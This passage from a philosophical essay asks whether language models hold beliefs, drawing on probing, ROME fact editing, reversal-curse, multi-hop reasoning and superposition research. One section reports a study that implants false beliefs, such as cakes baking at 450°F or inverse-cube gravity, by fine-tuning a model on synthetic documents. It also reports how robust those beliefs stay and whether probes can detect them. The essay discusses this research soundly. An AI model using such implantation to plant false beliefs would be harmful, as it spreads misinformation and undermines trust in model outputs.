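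*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes on Llama-3.1-70B as it read about objects being moved in and out of boxes, and found no consistent record of all the boxes' contents at the final word. The model seems to store facts at the points in the text where it read them and retrieve them when needed. A researcher who searched only the final word's activation for the proposition that the watch is in box 3 could therefore miss it, even though the model can answer correctly when asked where the watch is.

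It is less clear how stable these representations are. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025) reports that models' representations of other people's beliefs are structured and can be edited to correct wrong inferences, but are sensitive to changes in the prompt. A follower of Fodor might also worry that lookbacks are evidence only about the story character's beliefs, not the model's own.

### How much sentence structure this amounts to

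These experiments bear mostly on three of the six properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues attribute to a language of thought: discrete constituents, role-filler independence and predicate-argument structure.

The case for discrete constituents is strong, because researchers can replace Italy without changing Greg, Anna or Peru, and can swap the pairings without changing any of the four words. But some of this separation comes from the input. A transformer starts with one vector per token, so a separate state for Italy at the position of the word "Italy" is unsurprising. The more impressive finding is that the pairing is also a separate part, which researchers can remove and replace.

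The evidence for role-filler independence is mixed. The same tags work with different names and countries, so the tag doesn't depend on the filler. However, most of the texts put people in one role and countries, jobs or foods in the other, so no one had to appear in both roles, as Greg does in "Greg teaches Anna, and Anna's brother teaches Greg". One of Dai and colleagues' domains had people in both roles, as in "Eric is married to Tara". But they say they haven't studied how a model assigns indices when something changes role partway through a text, which is the case that matters most for the thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John.

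The grid also differs between domains. A projection fitted to stories about countries did not always recover the indices in stories about jobs. Dai and colleagues improved the match by shifting the activations from one domain to line up with the other, and concluded that the grids share a common structure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they calculated a separate shift for each cell. Moving each cell's average onto that of the matching cell would improve the fit even if the two grids had quite different layouts.

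Binding tags alone don't provide predicate-argument structure. They mark that Greg goes with Italy, but a predicate has to contribute what is true of him. The grid does better because it has a separate coordinate for the relation that stays the same from one person to another, so LIVES IN applied to Greg and LIVES IN applied to Anna share a part. The existing evidence doesn't show that this coordinate distinguishes a claim from its denial, because the texts were mostly plain affirmative statements. A useful test would be to change the text to "Greg doesn't live in Italy" and see whether Italy's position changes. If Italy stayed in the same cell, the cell would represent only that the text connects the two, and something else would have to represent whether the connection holds.

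### When the decoder supplies the structure

A method that outputs propositions may have supplied their structure itself. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, shows how much structure a method can add. The stories in the study describe people who pick things up, walk around and put them down. If Mary picks up a football and goes to the garden, the football is now in the garden, although no sentence states this. Liu trained a decoder to read each person's location and each object's holder from Qwen2.5-7B's activations, and to track both from sentence to sentence. A fixed rule then assigned each held object its holder's location. The decoder located objects correctly 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for a simple linear probe for object locations.

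Liu then replaced the activations with the model's input embeddings for the current sentence. These are the word vectors before any layer has processed them, so they carry no information about earlier sentences. The decoder did just as well, at 98.5 per cent. It must have tracked the story itself, so its success is not evidence that the language model did.

This is a serious warning about decoding, but it applies less to the binding experiments, where swapping two tags changed the language model's own answers. A decoder could not have done that. The propositional probes are somewhere in between, because they needed the right 50 dimensions to pair names with countries, but the researchers supplied the word LivesIn.

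### Right binding, wrong answer

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studies cases where a probe and a model disagree. The prompts listed six pairs of words, followed by distracting text and a question about one pair. In one set of 400 trials, the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a small model, chose the wrong word 272 times. A probe of its activations picked the right word in 225 of those 272 trials (83 per cent), compared with 17 per cent expected from guessing among the six.

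A model that gives the wrong answer may contain information about the right one without believing it. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example. Suppose the right answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. A model always gives A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. It will choose A every time, even though B's score shows which answer is right. The information is present right up to the output, but the model has no tendency to act on it. A dispositionalist would hardly call that a belief, and most representationalists wouldn't either, since the difference in B's score plays no role in what the model does.

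Interventions give some reason to think that the decoded state influences the model's answers. When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations towards the correct answer, they repaired 241 of 271 errors in the fully trained model, compared with 21 when they pushed in a random direction. Pushing towards whatever answer the probe had decoded repaired 174. They caution that the model may not use the same direction without intervention. The decoding was also fragile. In another test, a probe trained on the model's final state with one wording of the task was right on only 14 per cent of the model's errors with a different wording.

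### Whether any of these representations is fit to be a belief

"Representationalist folk mentalism" is the view that having a belief means having an internal representation with the appropriate content, and that language models have such states or at least robust precursors of them. Some philosophers find this view attractive but think accepting it would be premature. They argue that neither probes nor interventions have yet uncovered the right kind of representations in state-of-the-art models. Their argument leaves open that such representations exist, and they offer it as a guide for future research.

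The binding experiments are probably the hardest evidence for a sceptic to explain away. They identify states with a specific content, show how the parts of that content fit together, and change the model's answers in the way we would expect if the states had that content. If sceptics complained only that nobody has found representations of propositions in language models, I think these experiments would come close to answering them.

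But representing a proposition isn't the same as believing it, and the sceptics have a better case against belief than against representation. The model would presumably bind Greg to Italy in the same way whether the text came from a population register or a novel. To show that the bound state can serve as a belief, researchers could present the same sentence in both settings and ask the model to address a real letter to Greg. If the model used the binding to address the letter only when the source was the register, they could look for the internal difference responsible and test whether copying it into the novel case made the model address the letter to Italy there too. The existing experiments also cover only models that are small by current standards and facts that a model needs only until the end of the text.

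## Editing stored facts and following their consequences

A standing belief, such as the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, has to last from one conversation to the next, so Chalmers would look for it in the weights. Researchers can edit weights as well as activations. They can change a model so that it places the tower in Rome, then check whether it also concludes, as a person would, that the tower is in Italy, that the Colosseum is nearby, and that Rome's landmarks include the tower.

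### Finding a fact and rewriting it

The best-known method comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It starts with causal tracing, which compares three runs of one model. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses track of which building the sentence is about. They then repeat the corrupted run but restore one activation vector to its clean value. The effect of that vector is

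effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one vector restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Meng and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls 1,000 facts. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, MLPs contributed much more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once the model has read its name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

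To test this, they treated one matrix in an MLP as a table. Its input, or key, identifies a subject, and its output, or value, carries the subject's attributes. Suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0, 1), while the value for "in Paris" is (3, 1) and the value for "in Rome" is (1, 4). This matrix gives "in Paris" for both buildings:

W = [[3, 3], [1, 1]]

To move the tower, we subtract the value it has from the value we want, which gives (1, 4) − (3, 1) = (−2, 3), and add the result to the first column, the one that the tower's key selects:

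new W = [[1, 3], [4, 1]]

The tower's key now gives (1, 4), which stands for Rome, and the Louvre's still gives (3, 1), which stands for Paris. In a real model the keys overlap, so editing the tower's location would slightly change the Louvre's too. The full method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), uses statistics from Wikipedia text to keep this interference small.

After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96 per cent when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the right answer 75 per cent of the time, down from 78 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 40 per cent. When an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine.

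Edits to the Eiffel Tower's location can have similar effects. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a model that was edited to place the tower in Berlin and then said that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared the patterns active inside a model before and after an edit that moved the tower from Paris to Rome. Patterns associated with Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and those associated with French history disappeared. The edit therefore activated much of what the model associates with Rome, but this does not show that the model drew inferences from the tower's new location.

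Budding regards such results as preliminary evidence that language models have "tacit knowledge" in the sense Martin Davies defined in 1990. Tacit knowledge in this sense is a structure that has a meaning and causes a system's behaviour, but can't simply be read off the system. It differs from the tacit beliefs discussed earlier, which follow easily from stored ones. Editing also seems to support Stich's argument from single beliefs as causes. That argument requires beliefs to be separate internal states, and researchers appear to be able to change one belief while leaving its neighbours mostly unchanged.

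### Where an edit works and where the fact is

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing works best where causal tracing locates a fact, as it should if tracing finds where the model stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually change, but the editing method ROME still worked on them. On a scale where 100 per cent is a complete success, ROME averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and over 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last.

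Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 tended to be edited slightly less successfully there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Tracing was also little help when the researchers tried to erase or strengthen facts.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others. This makes sense for a network that keeps a running sum, because a large enough contribution towards "Rome" can outweigh several towards "Paris". The old fact may still be in the weights. A successful edit therefore shows that changing certain weights is enough to change the answer, but not that the model stored the fact in those weights or used any weights only for that fact, since many facts share the same ones. This removes most of the support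 that editing seemed to give to Stich's argument.

### Ripple effects

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues released RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit. The table illustrates its six kinds of test, mostly with the move to Rome.

| Test | Example of a correct response after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Rome's landmarks include the Eiffel Tower. |
| Compositionality I | The tower is in Italy. |
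| Compositionality II | The best-known tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company is in Rome. |
| Subject aliasing | "La dame de fer", a French nickname for the tower, is in Rome. |
| Preservation | If an edit gives someone a new sibling, the existing siblings remain. |
| Relation specificity | The tower is still made of iron. |

The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods such as ROME averaged less than 50 per cent on these tests and failed especially often on logical generalisation and compositionality, though larger models did better. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that ROME's edits also scored much lower when the test reversed the sentence or used a synonym, and compared what the edits changed to brittle word patterns. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to two newer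 models that write by filling in hidden words. The models scored 33 and 50 per cent on logical generalisation, but on only nine and eight facts.

These failures are weaker evidence against inner sentences than they may seem. Someone with a belief box would have many sentences about the tower, including one that says it stands near the Seine. If a surgeon replaced only the sentence naming its city, the others would remain, and the person would give inconsistent answers until they noticed the conflict. On a map, moving the tower's dot to Rome immediately changes what is near it. Poor ripple effects therefore count more heavily against a single inner map than against a collection of sentences.

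It is also unclear what should follow from some edits. If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, someone may have moved it there, or Eiffel's company may have built it there. A believer would want to know which before deciding whether Paris held its 1889 exhibition without the tower. Tests that use facts new to the model are easier to interpret, because no older stored facts conflict with them.

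### Facts learned in one direction

Language models that learn a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse. In the standard example, repeated in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025), a model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer often can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The original study found this failure in models of every size it tested. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", so a fair test has to use the proper inverse relation, such as "son of" for "mother of".

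*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the order of words in training, rather than a failure to understand inverse relations, was the main cause of the models' reversal failures. When training included both orders, the models did almost equally well in both directions.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what changes inside a model when training removes the reversal curse. The training data gave many facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but gave the test facts in only one. After ordinary training to predict the next word, accuracy on the reversed test questions was near zero. After training to reconstruct sentences with some words hidden, Gemma 3 4B correctly answered 45 per cent of reversed questions about fictional celebrities and 17 per cent of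 those about nonsense creatures. Accuracy fell back to zero when this training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

The successful models did not seem to have a single representation of each fact. Their activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. The researchers also subtracted the vector for each reversed fact from the vector for the original and trained a probe on the differences. In Gemma, the probe could not distinguish these differences from those between unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored two separate entries, but caution that a linear probe would miss a more complicated link. They also took the activations just before the model answered. Since the two questions have different answers, the vectors might differ there even if both answers came from one stored fact.

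### Two steps without writing anything down

A stored belief should also combine with other stored beliefs. For example, naming the element whose atomic number is Nikola Tesla's age at death requires recalling that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Models can write out these steps, but in tests of "latent" reasoning they have to answer immediately.

Early results were poor. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts so that no model could have memorised the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested newer models on real facts. It used questions where always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

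| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro included the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. These numbers contain no useful information but give the model more positions at which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 per cent on two-step questions. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. When the prompt listed all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two-step or three-step questions, so its errors seem to come from retrieving facts from its weights partway through the reasoning.

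GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, can follow longer chains of facts than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani set a question that takes three steps: which inventor Belgrade's airport honours, how many letters his surname has, and which element has that atomic number. The models had to reply with only the element. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, and Sol in 30 per cent. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra was right 70 per cent of the time and Sol never. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city, Astra's score fell to 20 per cent. Subramani used only 24 prompts and calls the study unsystematic. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used 37 benchmarks, also found a large improvement on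 tasks that require steps in sequence.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-27B first represents the intermediate item, such as the number 86, and then the answer. This can fail in a standard transformer, which runs through its layers once, because it may work out the intermediate item only after passing the layers that could supply the next fact. Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from being a looped transformer, which reuses layers and so gets several chances to look things up.

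But looping may not be enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used artificial data to test transformers on two-step questions whose intermediate item had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer and a looped one both answered almost none correctly. Zhang and Chen then designed three looped networks that pass the intermediate item to the second loop as a word vector, the same form it would have if someone had typed it. Two of the three answered almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When these two were trained on every word, their accuracy rose and then declined.

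This result also helps explain one-way recall. In ROME's table, Rome is a value when the question is where the tower is, but it would have to be a key when the question is what Rome contains. If the vectors for the two uses are unrelated, the value from one look-up can't serve as the key for another. Fodor's inner symbols avoid this problem because the symbol for Rome is the same wherever it occurs. Zhang and Chen's networks succeeded when the design provided something similar.

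### Implanting a belief with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on documents that another model had written as if a false claim were true. For each claim, they used 40,000 of these documents, including news articles and textbook passages, plus 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared this method with persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, a newer method for editing weights directly.

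The researchers measured the depth of a belief in three ways. To test how widely the model applied the cake claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that made the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they used probes to check whether the model represented the claim as it represents true statements.

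AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Prompted models applied the claims widely but often abandoned them under pressure. Training on documents did well on both kinds of test unless a claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A dispositionalist could call this an in-between case of belief. When claims were plausible, even long reasoning rarely led the model to reject them. Qwen3-32B sometimes mentioned that 350°F is the common advice but still chose 450°F.

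Ordinary truth probes classified most of the claims as true, whether the researchers had introduced them through documents or prompts. But prompted models often gave up the same claims when challenged, which is another reason not to treat a high truth score as endorsement. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate false statements from true ones. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible, such as those about events after the model's original training data ended. The synthetic documents also differed from ordinary text in style, so the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the claims a probe can pick out.

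The documents were based on a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, and this description included some of the claim's consequences. The model may therefore have learned some conclusions directly instead of inferring them. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents were important to success. But the gravity claim also affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets, a topic that seems remote enough from the claim to suggest some inference.

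Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on documents about one false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, a side effect that adding a sentence to a belief box shouldn't have. They also trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of claims, each preceded by a label that stated the claim, and then put new claims in the label. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the new claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9 per cent to 86 per cent. The model abandoned these beliefs more easily under challenge than beliefs from separate training. Even so, a sentence in the prompt can apparently function much like a standing belief if the model has been trained to use it that way.

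### How far human lapses excuse the models

Fodor's stored sentences are supposed to be available to any inference that needs them, a property Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call inferential promiscuity. One-way recall is evidence against models storing facts this way. The sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" has parts for both people and the relation, so it contains the answer whether the question is who his mother is or who her son is. A table that maps subjects to attributes would fail in the same way the models do.

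People have similar lapses. Most adults can recite the alphabet but struggle to say it backwards, and language learners often recognise words they can't produce. Nobody infers that these people lack beliefs, so the reversal curse can't show that models lack them either. It might not show that models lack stored sentences either. A letter filed under the sender's name is hard to find if you know only who received it, but once you find it you can read both names. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that models use facts in the prompt much more flexibly than facts in their weights, so a model that wrote down who Tom Cruise's mother is could then easily say who her son is.

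I think this reply successfully defends machine belief but only partly defends the idea of stored sentences. Someone who has just learned who Tom Cruise's mother is can normally name her son at once, whereas the models scored near zero. If the only problem were how the fact is retrieved, training should be able to add a second way to retrieve the same stored fact, but the limited evidence suggests that it stores the fact a second time instead. When a model solves the problem by writing the fact down, the text has the required parts, but the weights may contain only what the model needs to produce the text.

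Few people could answer the question about the Danube without pausing to think, but Astra, one of the newest models, usually can. It clearly uses some stored facts as premises for others, which a one-step table can't do, but this doesn't show that it could reverse a fact it learned in only one direction. A useful test would teach a model like Astra an invented fact, for example that Ada is Tom's mother, and then ask whether Ada is Tom's mother or his daughter. The question supplies both names, so the model should find the entry easily, but it would need more than a bare association between the names to answer.

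## Superposition and what counts as one representation in a network

Many facts share the same weights in a language model, which is why editing one of them can disturb others. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks that store facts this way, then beliefs don't exist. They took no position on whether human memory does work that way.

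### Sixteen propositions in one network

The argument starts from what Ramsey and colleagues called propositional modularity. In everyday psychology, beliefs are separate states with contents, and one can cause a thought or action while another plays no part. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we normally assume that there is a fact about which one did. Sentences in a belief box would fit this picture well, since a mechanism could use one without using the other.

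Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that doesn't seem to fit it. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight digits of each input stood for a kind of animal and the last eight for something it might have, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111 and "Cats have fur" was 11001100 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs", and stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network has 68 connection weights and five biases (constants added to a unit's input), and all its answers depend on these 73 numbers.

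A second network learned the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra proposition. If the networks had stored sentences, the second would have had just one more sentence than the first. Instead, each answer depends on many weights, each of which also contributes to many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one proposition helped to cause a given answer. They added that countless other networks could store the information that dogs have fur without sharing any feature that connectionist theory could describe, whereas everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a way that supports predictions.

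### Patterns, dispositions and higher levels

Some critics identified the belief with the pattern of activity in the hidden units. For "Dogs have fur" this pattern was (21, 75, 73, 12), which differed from the pattern for every other proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the pattern exists only while the network is processing that proposition, whereas a standing belief can last for years. The pattern could still be an occurrent representation of the proposition, but producing one is not enough for belief, because the network also produces a pattern for "Fish have legs", which it classifies as false.

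Perhaps the standing belief is the disposition to produce the pattern, which the network has even when idle, as sugar is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that such dispositions last but denied that they are separate. They couldn't see what it would mean for the disposition about the hotel to help produce a conclusion while the one about the train did nothing. *Moving Beyond Content‐Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Shea, 2021) also describes a basic deep network as a large collection of input-output dispositions. Shea considers this a good model of what people do automatically, but not of deliberate reasoning.

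A third group of critics accepts Ramsey and colleagues' account of the network but denies that it threatens belief. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares the argument to inferring from quantum physics that there are no tables or chairs. The philosopher Bogdan denies that everyday psychology is committed to any definite architecture of the mind. He regards it as a practice for using and sharing information about other people, not as an early theory of how their minds work. These replies suit a dispositionalist or an interpretationist. They help followers of Fodor less, since Fodor's view requires individual beliefs to be causes, and they don't explain why we think Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the hotel and not his belief about the train.

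Ramsey and colleagues also considered whether their network might store propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. A computer, for example, can scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory and still delete that sentence alone. They conceded that finding such storage in their network would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect it.

There is more reason to expect one now. A memory with only two weights shows how facts can share every weight and remain separate. Suppose that a question about the hotel produces the key (0.6, 0.8), and one about the train produces (−0.8, 0.6). The memory takes the dot product of the key with its weights, and a high result means "not running". To store a strength of 5 for each fact, we multiply each key by 5 and add the results:

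(3, 4) + (−4, 3) = (−1, 7)

Both weights now serve both facts. But when the hotel key arrives, the dot product is 5, and all of it comes from (3, 4), because the hotel key's dot product with (−4, 3) is zero. So there is a definite answer about which stored fact was used. Subtracting (3, 4) from the weights would also erase the fact about the hotel and leave the one about the train, and ROME edits depend on similar arithmetic. If the keys overlapped, the answer would be a matter of degree, with one fact contributing most of the dot product and others a little. Ramsey and colleagues may still be right about their own network, since four hidden units can't keep 16 propositions apart in this way, whereas the keys in a language model have thousands of entries.

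### More features than dimensions

A model's activation vectors may also have to represent far more properties, or features, than they have numbers. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model does this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions to represent three cities. It could give each city a vector of length 1 at 120 degrees to the other two, with Paris at (1, 0), Rome at (−0.5, 0.87) and Madrid at (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5. The model adds the vectors of the active features, and the table shows the dot product of that sum with each city's vector.

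| Active | Sum | Paris reading | Rome reading | Madrid reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Paris and Rome | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one city active, setting negative readings to zero recovers it exactly. With two active, this still identifies the right pair, but at half strength. A component that reads only the Paris direction couldn't distinguish Paris and another city from Paris alone at half strength. With all three active, they cancel out, and the vector is the same as if none were.

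Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements for themselves. They trained networks to compress a list of features, x, into fewer numbers and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the features' directions. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the active features, and multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of that sum with each direction. Adding b shifts these dot products, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Given five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when all the features were usually active. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing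 to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates that when two neighbouring features are active, each reads 1.31 instead of 1. The errors are worse when the two active features aren't neighbours. Each then reads only 0.19, and the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss both active features and detect the inactive one.

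Such errors matter less in large models because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and most features are rarely active. For example, most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks are in effect noisy simulations of much larger ones in which each feature would have its own unit. They warned that it was very unclear how far their results extended beyond toy networks.

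Superposition seems less of a threat to machine belief than the 1990 network did, because each overlapping feature still has its own direction. If we subtract Rome, (-0.5, 0.87), from the sum for Paris and Rome, (0.5, 0.87), we get exactly Paris, (1, 0). But we can do this only if we know the features' directions, since (0.5, 0.87) could equally be a single feature that points that way.

### How dictionaries divide a model's activations

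To find the directions in a real model, researchers train sparse autoencoders on its activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few of them. An encoder computes how active each entry in the dictionary is, and a decoder adds up the active entries to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + a penalty for using many entries

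Some versions keep only a fixed number of the most active entries instead of using a penalty. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry to work out what it stands for. The entries are often easy to interpret, and many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the features the model really uses.

But the size of the dictionary affects which entries it contains. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can have one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Since training rewards describing each input with fewer entries, the larger dictionary may contain only combinations, even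 if the network represents colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries. The larger ones had entries for things the smaller ones missed, as well as narrower or combined versions of entries in the smaller ones. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the entries, an entry for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A follower of Fodor would ask whether the model has a single symbol for Einstein or a description built from other symbols. A dictionary can't answer this, because a researcher could get either result by choosing a different size. Intervening on the model might help answer it. If removing the "Germany" part changed the model's answers about Einstein's birthplace but not his profession, the model would be using that part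 separately.

Dictionaries of the same size also differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that were trained on the same activations and differed only in their random starting weights. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared only 30 per cent of their entries, and two for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in each had no match in the other eight. Many unmatched entries were easy to interpret. The paper concludes that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses.

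Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more order in these differences. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. About half of the entries recurred in nearly every run, and about a tenth in almost none. Deleting recurring entries damaged the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, which often stood for superficial things such as punctuation or fragments of words. Although the unstable entries didn't recur individually, they spanned much the same subspace in every run. This is possible because different sets of directions can span the same subspace, just as any position in a field can be described using north and east or the directions of two adjoining fences.

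Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of entries that recurred across runs fell sharply. Automatic methods still produced high-scoring descriptions of the entries. Such a description is therefore poor evidence that an entry stands for anything the model has learned, and recurrence across runs is better evidence.

### Features that are not lines

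Some features don't correspond to a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the days of the week lie around a circle, and those for colours lie on a curved surface with hue running around it. A circle can place Sunday next to Monday, while a line running from Monday to Sunday would put them far apart. When the researchers gradually moved the activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the arrangement affects what the model does.

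Sparse autoencoders tend to cover such a curve with many entries, each responding to part of it. Different runs can divide the same curve differently, which would explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries. Pushing activations along one entry's direction moves them off the curve, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering models with single entries often fails.

There are several candidates for the vehicle that represents Wednesday in such a model.

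| Candidate | What would represent Wednesday | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A unit that is active for Wednesday | Many units respond to several unrelated things. |
| Direction | A line from the centre of the circle through Wednesday | Going further along the line leaves the circle without reaching another day. |
| Region | The part of the circle around Wednesday | It has no exact border with Tuesday. |
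| Subspace | The plane that contains the circle | The plane represents the day of the week, and only a position in it picks out Wednesday. |
| Dictionary entry | One or more entries that respond near Wednesday | Another dictionary may divide the circle differently. |

A follower of Fodor could accept the region as an inner word, since his theory doesn't specify what inner words look like. But the rule that produced "the match is off" only needed to check whether two symbols had the same shape, and it made no use of near resemblances. When days are arranged on a circle, a network can use the resemblances between them. It could get from any day to the next by one rotation, without applying a rule to a stored sentence about which day follows which.

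### Three criteria applied to "Dogs have fur"

Which candidate is right depends on what makes something a vehicle, and the network that Ramsey and colleagues built is small enough to compare some proposals. In 1991, Tim van Gelder proposed that representations are superposed when a network uses the same resources for all of them. In the Ramsey network, the four hidden units and their connections to the output take part in every answer, so by this standard they carry both "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have scales", and neither has its own vehicle. This accurately describes what troubled Ramsey and colleagues. But the memory with two weights is superposed in the same sense, and we could still erase its facts one at a time, so representations can share resources and still be separate causes.

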